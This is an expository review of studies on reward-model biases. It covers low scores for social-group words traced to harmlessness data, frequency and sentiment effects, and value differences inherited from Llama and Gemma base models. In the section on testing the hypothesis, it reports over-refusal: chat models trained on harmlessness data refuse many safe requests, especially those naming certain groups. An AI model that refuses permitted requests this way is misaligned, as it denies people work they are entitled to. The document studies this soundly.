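Researchers had already found this kind of error in toxicity classifiers, programs that estimate how offensive a comment is. Christian and colleagues cite three studies of it, the earliest by Dixon and colleagues in 2018, who asked why classifiers so often flagged harmless comments that mentioned a social group. According to *SS-BERT* (2021), they found that words for groups appeared much more often in toxic than in non-toxic comments, and concluded that classifiers had learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. They balanced the data by adding non-toxic comments containing the words, much like the 80 extra comparisons in the example above.

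Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, reported that a model trained on an existing dataset classified "You are a good woman" as sexist. They tried three remedies: removing gender associations from the numerical representations of words that the classifier takes as input, adding copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped, and also training the classifier on a larger body of text. These methods reduced the measured gender bias by 90–98%. Changing the data removed most of the bias, which is good evidence that the data caused it.

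Google's Perspective API, which *The New York Times* and other sites have used to screen comments, had the same fault. It tended to give higher toxicity scores to comments containing words like "woman" and "gay". *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020) attributes this to training data that often mentioned these groups disrespectfully. As a result, websites could censor people for describing themselves. A developer who filtered pretraining text with such a classifier would remove the same people's writing from the base model's training data.

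Later work treated the problem as one of sampling. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) argue that datasets of abusive language contain more abusive sentences with words like "gay" than they would if the word and the abuse were unrelated. They corrected for this by weighting some training examples more than others. The method needs no new labels, only a list of group words, and it reduced the bias without significantly worsening the classifiers' performance on new material.

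Earlier tests for bias usually picked a cut-off score above which a comment counted as toxic, and the choice of cut-off could drastically change the result. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposes measures that don't need a cut-off and provides 450,000 comments labelled for the groups they mention. Measures of this sort would suit reward models, which output scores without sorting text into categories.

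The third study that Christian and colleagues cite, by Sap and colleagues in 2019, is about racial bias in hate speech detection. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) looks for a related bias in reward models, using benchmark answers in African American Language. Some reward models reversed their choice between two answers when the dialect changed, and many of these reversals went against helpfulness or harmlessness. The paper also finds that African American Language is rare in preference data. A word or dialect can therefore score low because raters often rejected it or because they rarely saw it.

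The analogy with classifiers is imperfect. A toxicity classifier learns from single labeled comments, so it can learn to treat a word as toxic just because the word is more common in toxic comments. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so for it to learn to score a word low, the word has to be more common in the rejected answer than in the accepted answer it is paired with.

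### What harmlessness data contain

The best evidence on this point comes from *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an audit of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The crowdworkers had no definition of harm to follow, and some tried to elicit descriptions of violent crimes while others asked what one might write in alphabet soup. The auditors grouped the provocations into ten topics, including racist language, theft, drugs and sexual content. They also searched the data for 50 identity terms from a study by Dixon and colleagues, and found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more frequent in the helpful part.

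This doesn't directly support the hypothesis, because the auditors counted words in the *prompts*. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so a group word there doesn't by itself make the accepted answer more or less likely than the rejected one to contain it.

The auditors read 4,200 randomly chosen conversations, each with the reply that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% of these replies were desirable, such as a refusal on safety grounds or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to perform, for instance by producing nonsense or saying that it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

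These shares partly support the hypothesis and partly weaken it. An accepted reply that just says "I don't understand" rarely contains a group word, so if the rejected reply is an insult, the word would appear only there. But where both replies were harmful, both may have contained the group word, and its effects would mostly cancel out. The data are public, so anyone could settle the question by counting group words in the accepted and rejected replies of each pair.

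Many of the ten reward models learned from other data, and Christian and colleagues complain that poor documentation makes it hard to trace a behaviour to a cause. Several of the models used Skywork's preference data, whose second version contains about 77,000 comparisons. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the paper on these data, builds on earlier safety work such as WildGuard, a project on detecting harmful requests and refusals.

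Safety comparisons could have a large effect even if they make up a small share of a dataset. In the simplified model above, a word's weight depends only on the comparisons that contain it. If "lesbians" rarely appears in requests for recipes or computer code, a few hundred safety comparisons could determine its score, even among 77,000 others.

### Rival explanations

Low scores are surely due in part to the question. A social group is an odd answer when asked for the greatest thing ever, and a good reward model should score odd answers low. This may also explain much of the low rank of "Human sexual activity", which reads like a textbook heading. The models rank the plainer title "Sex", which means nearly the same thing, at about 2,023rd on average, almost 3,900 places higher.

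However, oddness can't explain the bottom of the token lists, where group words rank below thousands of answers that make less sense. Llama and Gemma share about 85,500 tokens, most of which are odd answers. Even if 500 of the shared tokens were group words, a random draw of 20 would contain about 0.1 group words on average, but the small Gemma-based model has 14 in its lowest 20.

Associations from pretraining are a more serious alternative explanation. In the small Gemma-based model, "pathologist" has the same score as "blacks", −9.25. Raters are unlikely to have rejected many answers for insulting pathologists, so the word's association with disease and death is a more likely cause. Pretraining text also favours some groups over others. Dodge and colleagues asked a question-answering model 294,000 questions, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. Its answers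 favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab".

But bad associations alone should raise a word's score on the question about the worst thing, and the group words score low on that question too. The small Gemma-based model also has both "Jews" and "Arabs" among its lowest sums, although web text treats them differently. A general rule against naming groups fits these results better than inherited bad associations do.

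Christian and colleagues checked the pretraining explanation by adding up the log probabilities that ten Gemma chat and base models gave each token as the best and as the worst thing. They found no taboo words at the bottom of the resulting lists. This is weak evidence, since even a taboo word is a more likely reply than the fragments of code and foreign words that fill the bottom.

The original 7-billion-parameter Gemma, before any training as an assistant, has "Sex" among its twenty most probable first words for the greatest thing ever, but the version with assistant training does not. This suggests that the change may have happened after pretraining, though it is only one word in one model, and the reward models in the study use the later Gemma 2.

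The explanations are also harder to tell apart because the ten reward models started from versions of Llama and Gemma that had already had assistant training. That training may have included Meta's or Google's own harmlessness training, so a penalty on group words could have come from it even if the reward model's developer added no safety data.

Results from the two smaller Ray2333 models suggest that the low scores come from the preference data. Both models were trained on the same comparisons but have different base models, and both have many group words among their lowest sums. However, Ray2333's larger Llama-based model has almost none, which might be due to differences in size, base model or training.

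The makeup of EloEverything's users is a weaker alternative explanation. If they are unusually fond of sex, or franker about it than most people, then its 45th place is too high, which explains part of the gap. But their tastes can't explain the low scores of group words in the token lists, which don't use their ranking.

Later studies tested reward models on full sentences about groups, where oddness matters less, and the results are mixed. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) finds that leading reward models prefer the sentence that goes against the stereotype when the subject is race or religion, but the stereotypical sentence when the subject is gender or profession. The two tendencies nearly cancel in an average. The split would make sense if safety raters paid more attention to racism and religious hatred than to stereotypes about gender and profession. *Reward Model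 Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reports that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes and that prompting them to adopt a group's point of view doesn't solve the problem. A low score for a group's name alone is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model will score a sentence about that group.

### Testing the hypothesis

An experiment on chat models by Chehbouni and colleagues comes closest to a causal test. They took three older language models that had not had extensive safety training and trained each on three versions of Anthropic's data: only the helpfulness comparisons, all the data, and all the data except comparisons whose prompt contained one of the 50 identity terms. They then measured how often the models refused safe and unsafe requests.

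| Starting model | Training data | Refuses safe requests | Refuses unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 large | All | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| GPT-2 large | Identity terms removed | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | All | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Identity terms removed | 17.17% | 39.34% |
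| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
| OPT 2.7B | All | 25.95% | 62.54% |
| OPT 2.7B | Identity terms removed | 21.41% | 59.30% |

The harmlessness data caused the refusals. To see whether the group in the request mattered, the researchers inserted each of the 50 terms into the same 50 prompts about discrimination. The GPT-2 model trained on all the data refused 92% of the safe requests that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Training without the comparisons that contained identity terms lowered the refusal rates for almost all groups.

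The effect of that removal is hard to interpret. The GPT-2 and OPT models also refused fewer unsafe requests afterwards, so they may have become less inclined to refuse anything, and Pythia's refusals of safe requests rose slightly. Chehbouni and colleagues first trained the models to imitate the preferred replies, many of which were confused apologies, and then used direct preference optimization, which trains a chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the GPT-2 model's outputs after training on all the data and in 0.1% after training on helpfulness only. Some of the refusals may therefore be imitations of those apologies, which wouldn't involve any penalty on group words. Refusals also differ from the concept ranking because they depend on a word in the request rather than in the answer.

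A direct test would train pairs of reward models from the same base model with the same settings. One model in each pair would be trained with safety comparisons, and the other with an equal number of extra helpfulness comparisons in their place. Researchers would then score group words against other words for people, such as "plumbers" and "neighbours", as both the best and the worst thing ever. If harmlessness training causes the low scores, group words should fall further behind the others in the model trained with safety comparisons. If oddness is the cause, the gap should be about the same in both models. In their sequel, Christian and colleagues trained reward models under this kind of control, but they varied the base model and the source and quantity of the data to study a different set of values.

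Much of the material for this test already exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues have three reward models, one trained on helpfulness data, one on harmlessness data and one on both, which would only need to score the list of words. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also describes reward models trained on the harmlessness comparisons alone. The test could also use the technique in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), which puts "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise identical answers and compares the scores. This would show whether a group word lowers the score of a good answer.

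The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset would allow an even better-controlled comparison because, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) explains, annotators ranked its answers separately for helpfulness and for safety. One could train one reward model on the helpfulness rankings and another on the safety rankings of the same answers, so that every group word appeared equally often in both models' training data. Running the experiment on a base model without assistant training, and then on a model with it, would show how much of the penalty existed before reward training began.

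## What besides human preference shapes the ranking?

If harmlessness training pushes "Jews" and "lesbians" down the token lists, their low scores at least come from people's choices, even if those choices carry over badly to one-word answers. A concept's score also depends on factors that have less to do with people's choices: whether the question asks for the best thing or the worst, how common the concept's name is, and which company's language model the developer started from.

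### The best thing and the worst thing

Christian and colleagues used two emotional-word lists common in psychology to see how wording affects the scores. The BING list marks words as positive or negative, and AFINN-111 rates them from −5 to 5. When words were scored as the greatest thing ever, positive ones generally scored higher than negative ones, as they should.

The researchers then fitted separate straight lines to the positive and negative words, with the slope showing how much the reward changes with each point of sentiment. The line was steeper for positive words in eight of the ten models, and in nine when the question used "best" instead of "greatest". This means the scores generally differ more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. When the question asked for the *worst* thing, negative words had the steeper slope on average,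 although only five models showed the effect.

The concept ranking's prompt asks for the greatest thing, so diseases and massacres probably get nearly equal scores, and their order means less. Asking for the worst thing and reversing the list might order the disasters better, but it would also change the order of everything else.

Christian and colleagues compare the effect to a finding about human choice. In experiments published in 1993, Eldar Shafir had people compare an "enriched" option, which had strong good and bad features, with an "impoverished" one, which had only bland features. One problem offered a holiday in a beautiful but expensive and distant place and a more ordinary holiday. People asked which they preferred tended to pick the beautiful, distant one, and so did people asked which they would cancel. Shafir argued that this happens because people look for good features when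 they choose and bad features when they reject, and the enriched option has more of both.

The human finding is disputed. In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) gave Shafir's eight original problems to 1,026 people. Two problems showed an effect similar to Shafir's, two showed the opposite effect and four showed none, so the overall effect was about zero. According to *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, the earlier Many Labs 2 replication project tested only the child custody problem and found a small effect in the opposite direction to Shafir's.

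Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the meaning of the features has changed. People in the original study saw "average working hours" as neutral in a parent, but people now see them as good. After Shafir and Cheek updated the features, 71% of people awarded custody to the enriched parent and 57% of another group denied it to the same parent. These add up to 128%, whereas consistent choices would add up to 100%. A second updated version gave 119%. The effect seems to be real, but it depends heavily on the material.

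The reward models' behaviour may not need a psychological explanation. "Cancer" and "traffic" are both wrong answers to a question about the best thing ever, so a sensible judge has little reason to rank one above the other, but "kindness" and "lunch" are both possible answers and one may be better. The reverse is true for a question about the worst thing. On this reading, the models are responding to the question, which is part of what they are meant to do.

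Christian and colleagues also suggest that asking raters which of two answers is better, as developers normally do, could make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers, where safety matters most. The Bradley-Terry formula treats "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" as the same record, so the wording could matter only if it changed which answer people picked. Shafir's experiments suggest that it sometimes does. However, some preference data come from asking which answer is worse. Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the more *harmful* reply for the company's harmlessness comparisons.

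The two questions also differ when answers are longer. In an automated search over three-token answers with the small Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring answer found for "greatest" scored 9.4, while the highest for "worst" scored 4.6. Christian and colleagues suggest that the model may generally score negative answers low, even when the question calls for one. Scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable, but the gaps between the highest and lowest scores found for each prompt are. The gap was 22.0 for "greatest", 20.7 for "best" and 17.1 for "worst", which gives the suggestion some support. When the researchers removed the request for a single word, the highest-scoring answers found for the worst thing ever were garbled statements that the matter is subjective or impossible to measure.

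### Common words and rare words

A word's score depends to some extent on how often people use it, though it should not. Christian and colleagues took word frequencies from the British National Corpus, a large sample of written and spoken English, and tested whether more common words scored higher. They used the logarithm of the frequency, so an increase from one to ten uses per million words counts as much as an increase from ten to a hundred. The table shows in how many of the ten models the effect was statistically significant, before and after the researchers controlled for sentiment.

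| Question | Before allowing for sentiment | After allowing for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The analysis adjusts for sentiment because positive words are more common in English than negative ones, so a model that favoured positive words and ignored frequency would still seem to favour common words. Christian and colleagues conclude that the frequency effect survives this adjustment, but for "best" it nearly disappears. "Best" and "greatest" mean almost the same thing here, and the models' scores for the two questions correlate strongly, so the drop to two models for "best" and five for "greatest" suggests an effect close to the threshold of significance. The regression that includes sentiment may also cover fewer words, since most words aren't on a sentiment list, and this alone would make significance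 harder to reach.

The result for "worst" is more robust. Common words tend to be positive, and positive words are poor answers to a question about the worst thing, so the effects of word frequency and sentiment partly cancel. After controlling for sentiment, eight models give higher scores to more common words.

Frequency doesn't dominate the ranking, since the small Gemma-based model ranks "felicity" second and the very rare "sonder" close behind. The analysis also covers only single tokens, and it is unclear what the frequency of a title such as "Freedom of the press" would be.

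Christian and colleagues liken the effect to mere exposure, the human tendency to like things more after seeing them more often, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968. They suspect that it carries over from pretraining. The layer that produces the reward takes as input the same internal state that the base model used to predict the next word. If some trace of those predictions remains after preference training, likely words could get higher rewards just for being likely.

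The raters themselves may also prefer familiar wording. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that people who judge AI answers systematically favour familiar text, and calls this typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which summarises that work, raters tend to favour the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the two answers are equally correct. A reward model that had learned the raters' preferences perfectly would then favour common wording too, and the frequency effect would be part of human preference, at least where answers are concerned.

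Training on more preference data could distinguish the two explanations. An effect of pretraining should weaken as the model learns from more of the raters' choices, but a bias in those choices should remain. The reward models that Christian and colleagues later trained on different amounts of data would suit this test.

A similar bias appears in chat models used as judges in place of people. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that these judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes its preferences as a judge. If this also holds for reward models, it would suggest that the bias comes from pretraining, but a chat model that gives a verdict in words works differently from a reward model.

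A frequency effect in a reward model could raise its agreement with the human ranking, because visitors to EloEverything may also favour things they have often come across.

### Freedom and love

Ray2333's two small reward models share their preference data but have different base models. The Llama-based model's three highest-scoring tokens for the greatest thing ever are all versions of "freedom", while versions of "love" top the Gemma-based model's list. In a 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues investigated whether this difference was specific to these two models or held generally between the Llama and Gemma families.

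They tested the same ten reward models with 54 prompts. The 27 positive prompts combine three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for one word. The 27 negative prompts use "worst", "most bad" and "most terrible" instead.

The researchers looked at groups of words that psychologists had sorted by meaning, rather than at individual words. Their main list covers agency, which is about achieving one's own goals, and communion, which is about relationships with others. Agency words include "freedom", "success" and "ability", while communion words include "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists have used this distinction to show that recommendation letters describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. A second list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, groups words under authority,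 care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

The agency and communion dictionary contains stems such as "achiev\*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. Filling in the endings automatically would have turned "win\*" into "winter" and "wing", so the researchers wrote out plausible endings by hand. The resulting word count for the test on the ten reward models is 263 in the main text but 162 in an appendix. For every model and prompt, the researchers found the median rank of the words in each group.

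On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, such as those asking for the worst thing ever. The reversal shows that the Llama-based models don't simply score agency words higher in any context.

The difference between the two families, measured by Cohen's d, was between 0.40 and 0.43, which psychologists usually place between a small and a medium effect. Cohen's d is the distance between two averages divided by the spread within the groups. If both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a randomly chosen member of the higher group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the lower one about 61% of the time. The difference is consistent, but the two families still overlap a great deal.

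Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words (words for love and friendship) and no agency words (words for freedom and opportunity). The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they favour agency only by comparison with the Gemma-based models.

The moral-foundations results are weaker. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. On the negative prompts, only the care difference reversed, and the fairness difference was not significant. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked about the best thing or the worst, which is hard to interpret as a difference in values.

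Ten models are also a small sample. The families differ in size too, since the six Llama-based models have 3 to 8 billion parameters and the Gemma-based ones have 2 or 27 billion. Size is still an unlikely explanation, because some Gemma-based models are smaller than the Llama-based ones and others are larger.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference, the language models they started from should have it too. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that the smaller Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 chat models gave to each of 82 agency and communion nouns as the next word after the prompt. Limiting the search to these nouns excluded common openers such as "The" and "A", which had cluttered their earlier attempt.

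The chat models had the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts. The original versions of both models also had it, before any training as an assistant. The families therefore already differed after pretraining, before either model had learned from people's choices between answers.

The researchers then looked for the largest differences between the two families in the whole vocabulary, without a list of words chosen in advance. Their method starts from the formula for an ideal result of RLHF. Suppose a chat model begins by giving answer $y$ the probability $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, and a reward model gives that answer the score $r(y)$. Training that rewards high scores and penalizes the chat model for moving too far from its starting point aims at the probabilities

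$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} + c$$

where $c$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

This equation works for any two language models that give every answer some probability, even if neither was trained from the other. One can therefore treat Llama as the result of training Gemma on some unknown reward model, and calculate the scores that reward model would have to give. Christian and colleagues call these scores implicit rewards. A word gets a high implicit reward if Llama gives it a much higher probability than Gemma does.

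In practice the raw ratio gives too much weight to junk. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 1% and Llama gives it 20%. The logarithm of the ratio is about 3.0. If some fragment of code goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the logarithm is 6.9, more than twice as large, though neither model would ever produce the fragment. The researchers corrected this by multiplying by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio,

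$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the probability in the first model and $q$ the probability in the second. "Freedom" now scores about 0.31 and the code fragment about 0.000000003.

To check the measure, the researchers gave a version of Gemma a known bias. They trained it to answer questions about the best thing with one of ten words, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", until it did so on prompts it hadn't seen in training. They then tested whether eight candidate measures could find the ten words by comparing the altered model with the original. Four measures put all ten words in the top ten when the prompt had the same chat format as in training. Without that format, the mixture-weighted log-ratio tied for first with one other measure. The researchers preferred the log-ratio because swapping the two models only reverses its list. The test was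 fairly easy, since the altered model rarely gave any other answer, but it shows that the measure can detect a large difference in values.

With Gemma's 2-billion-parameter chat model as the start and Llama's 3-billion-parameter one as the end, "Freedom" has the highest score, 0.50, among the 85,517 shared tokens. "Love" is second to last at −0.39, above only the asterisks used for bold type. The rest of the list is more mixed. "Information", "Knowledge" and "Discovery" are near the top, but so is "Friend", which is a communion word. "Hope", "Life" and "Connection" are near the bottom.

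Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 chat models with three Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair. "Freedom" was among the highest-scoring tokens in 17 pairs, and "Love" was in the bottom two in all 21. The pairs share the same ten models, so they are not independent confirmations, but they do show that the difference isn't limited to the small models.

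The gap also grew with model size, with one exception. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect is, if anything, stronger in larger models, but the measure could explain part of the growth. If a larger chat model gives nearly all its probability to one answer, the weighting makes any difference in that answer count for more, even if the model ranks the answers in the same order as a smaller one.

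### Does more preference data remove it?

Comparing finished reward models can't fully separate the effect of the base model from the effects of everything else their developers did. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own, starting from the same small Llama and Gemma chat models and keeping the data and all settings identical across base models. Some runs used Skywork's 77,000 comparisons. Others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a collection called Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 training steps, the researchers saved a copy of each model and used it to score the whole vocabulary.

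In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first four saved copies and then stayed about the same for the rest of training. By step 4,000 of about 9,600, the Llama-based model put roughly 88% of token pairs in their final order, and the Gemma-based model about 93%. Most of the change in the rankings happened early, so training longer on the same comparisons would probably not have closed the gap.

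The words that moved most between the first saved copy and the last brought the two models' rankings closer together. In the Gemma-based model, "choice" rose, while "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model, "families" and "marriages" rose, while "accuracy" and "decision" fell. The preference data therefore had some influence of their own, and they pushed the models in opposite directions because the models started on opposite sides.

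Changing the data source made little difference, but using more data helped. In these experiments, removing most of the gap between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons.

Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, didn't follow this pattern. A reward model that the researchers trained from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not shrink during training on Skywork's data and may have grown. The gap also persisted at 106,000 comparisons. At the end of the Skywork run, the Qwen-based model's highest-scoring answer was "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently a piece of "merchantability" from the legal notices in software licences. A human rater would be very unlikely to choose that as the greatest thing ever, so the base model presumably contributed a lot to its score.

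The two small Ray2333 models also kept a large gap, although the developer had trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons. They have the same base models as the pair in the controlled experiment, but Ray2333 used a regularised method, which keeps the base model's word-predicting layer and penalises changes that would damage its ability to write. Because this method is designed to preserve part of the base model, it could well preserve the base model's biases too. Christian and colleagues mention this possibility and say that confirming it would require more targeted experiments.

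The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This may also have preserved some of the base model's influence. Training every parameter might erase more of that influence, or erase it with less data. The figure of 100,000 comparisons therefore applies to two small models, one training method and one pair of values.

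A separate group reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied a cognitive science model of how polite speakers weigh competing aims to chat models at different points in their reinforcement learning. The largest changes came early in training. The choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback data or training method.

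### How much of the variation comes from the base model?

The two Oxford papers seem to differ on how much the base model matters. In the sequel, the base model accounts for over a quarter of the variation in how similarly the reward models rank tokens (R² = 0.27). In the 2025 study, a model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard accounted for most of the variation, and the base model accounted for little.

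Christian and colleagues compared ten models in pairs, calculating Kendall's tau between the two token rankings for each of the 45 pairs. They then tried to predict these values from four kinds of similarity: whether the two models had the same base model, whether they had the same developer, how close they were in size, and how close they were on the leaderboard. Each was a significant predictor by itself. In a regression with all four, only leaderboard position remained clearly significant, and the base model was borderline. The best combination was leaderboard position and base model, which had an R² of 0.80 and coefficients of 0.69 for leaderboard position and 0.05 for the base model.

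The base model explains 0.27 when it is the only predictor, but that figure includes the effects of anything correlated with the base model, such as leaderboard position. Three of the four Gemma-based models are at the top of the list of ten, followed by all six Llama-based models, so seven of the nine pairs of neighbours have the same base model. Leaderboard position can therefore explain much of what the base model explains alone, and ten models are too few to separate the two well.

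Leaderboard position is also an odd thing to hold constant, because it depends partly on a reward model's base model. A better language model generally makes a better judge, so adjusting for position removes some of the base model's real influence along with the overlap. Two models with similar positions may also make different judgements, since they can get different questions wrong.

The regression could have exaggerated the role of the leaderboard. The researchers write that they "flattened" the table of correlations into a single column before running it. If that column included each model's correlation with itself, which is always 1, the regression would attribute those entries mostly to leaderboard similarity. No two models share a position, so this measure equals 1 only when a model is paired with itself. For two different models it is never above 0.5 and averages about 0.15. Christian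 and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can check whether the column included these entries.

The training experiments are better evidence of the base model's effect than either regression, because they changed only the base model. The R² of 0.27 doesn't isolate that effect, and the small coefficient in the other regression doesn't show that the base model is unimportant.

### Differences between models and distance from people

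The sequel compares reward models only with each other. If a Llama-based model puts "freedom" first and a Gemma-based model puts "love" first, they can't both match the same human ranking, but the study includes no human ranking that would show which one differs. Both might be wrong, or each might be right for a different population, since people also differ in how they value independence and close relationships.

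The data to study this already exist. One could label the items on EloEverything's list that concern agency or communion, see where the site's users rank them, and check which family of reward models ranks them more similarly. The result would apply only to those users, but it would compare the inherited difference with a human standard.

The base model probably can't explain most of the distance between the reward models and people. On EloEverything's list, the average tau between two reward models is 0.55, so they order about 22% of the pairs of items differently. On each of those pairs, exactly one of the two models disagrees with the human ranking, which adds about 11 percentage points to a model's average disagreement with people. But a model's average tau with the human ranking is 0.29, so it disagrees with people on about 35% of pairs. The other 24 points or so come from pairs on which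 both models disagree with people.

Some of the 24 points may still reflect base models, since in nearly half of the possible pairs among the ten models, both models come from the same family. Llama and Gemma may also have acquired some of the same tendencies from similar web text. But the contrast between "freedom" and "love" is a difference between families, so it can't explain rankings that both families share, such as the low rank of "Human sexual activity".

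## Do other comparisons with human judgement give the same picture?

On average, the ten reward models order 64.5% of the pairs on EloEverything's list as people do (a tau of 0.29). Reward models trained on readers' votes on short stories agree with people more often, picking the more popular story 78% of the time. But the two figures come from very different tests, and the story models do worse than 64.5% on most writing unlike their training data.

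### Choosing between two stories

Creative writing is a good test of learned taste because a story has no correct answer to check. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in reply to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more upvotes as better. The dataset has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

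The researchers only paired stories that each had at least 10 upvotes, and the two counts had to differ by at least 25% of the higher one, so a story with 100 upvotes could be paired with one that had 70 but not one that had 80. The more popular story also had to be the later one, so that it couldn't have come out ahead just by collecting votes for longer. In 65% of the remaining pairs, the more popular story was also the longer one, so the researchers dropped pairs until length no longer predicted which story was more popular. Without this step, a reward model trained on the pairs strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

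| Judge | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on the story pairs | 78% |
| Language model trained to name the better story | 78% |
| Language model trained to explain its choice first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no training on the pairs | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, no training on the pairs | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no training on the pairs | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no training on the pairs | 58% |

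The best reward model is built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A Llama of that size that hasn't been trained on this forum's votes is barely better than guessing, so most of the agreement came from that training. Reward models can evidently learn a crowd's taste from enough examples.

Those learned preferences don't carry over well to other writing. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then had 46 crowdworkers in the United States and Britain choose between the stories the reward model rated highest and lowest for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 people judged each pair, and they preferred the higher-rated story 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues treat this as validation, but it is weak support, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. On five other sets of writing comparisons, mostly of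 AI-written text and edited drafts, the reward model's accuracy was 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the rest, where guessing would give 50%.

### Why 78% and 64.5% are not comparable

The story model had learned from tens of thousands of comparisons on the same forum, while the ten reward models learned from answers to requests, not from votes between concepts. The 56.4% for AI-written stories is more comparable to the concept result, since both involve unfamiliar material. The comparison is still rough, because EloEverything's ranking combines many people's votes, while the crowdworkers' figure counts each person's choice separately, so disagreement among them pulls it towards 50%.

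Agreement also depends on which pairs are counted. Fein and colleagues excluded pairs where the human preference was close, but tau counts every pair on the list, including neighbours that people barely distinguish. Suppose a model correctly orders 75% of the clearly separated pairs and 54% of the nearly tied ones. If the pairs are split evenly between the two kinds, its overall agreement is 64.5%. Excluding the near ties would raise the same model's agreement to 75%.

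Reddit's readers and the story model also had nearly the same task, picking the better story for a prompt, whereas the tasks of EloEverything's visitors and the ten reward models differed more. Neither figure comes with a noise ceiling.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

Developers more often compare reward models on benchmarks like *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), whose labels mostly record whether an answer is correct or follows instructions, rather than which answer people prefer. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

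The six domains differ in how their answers were labelled. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. Computer programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". For mathematics, the researchers took the majority answer among many attempts and verified every item by hand. In the safety domain, GPT-4o applied written rules about which requests a model should refuse, and people checked the examples. The "focus" domain tests whether an answer stays on topic, and its bad answers are a language model's responses to a slightly altered prompt.

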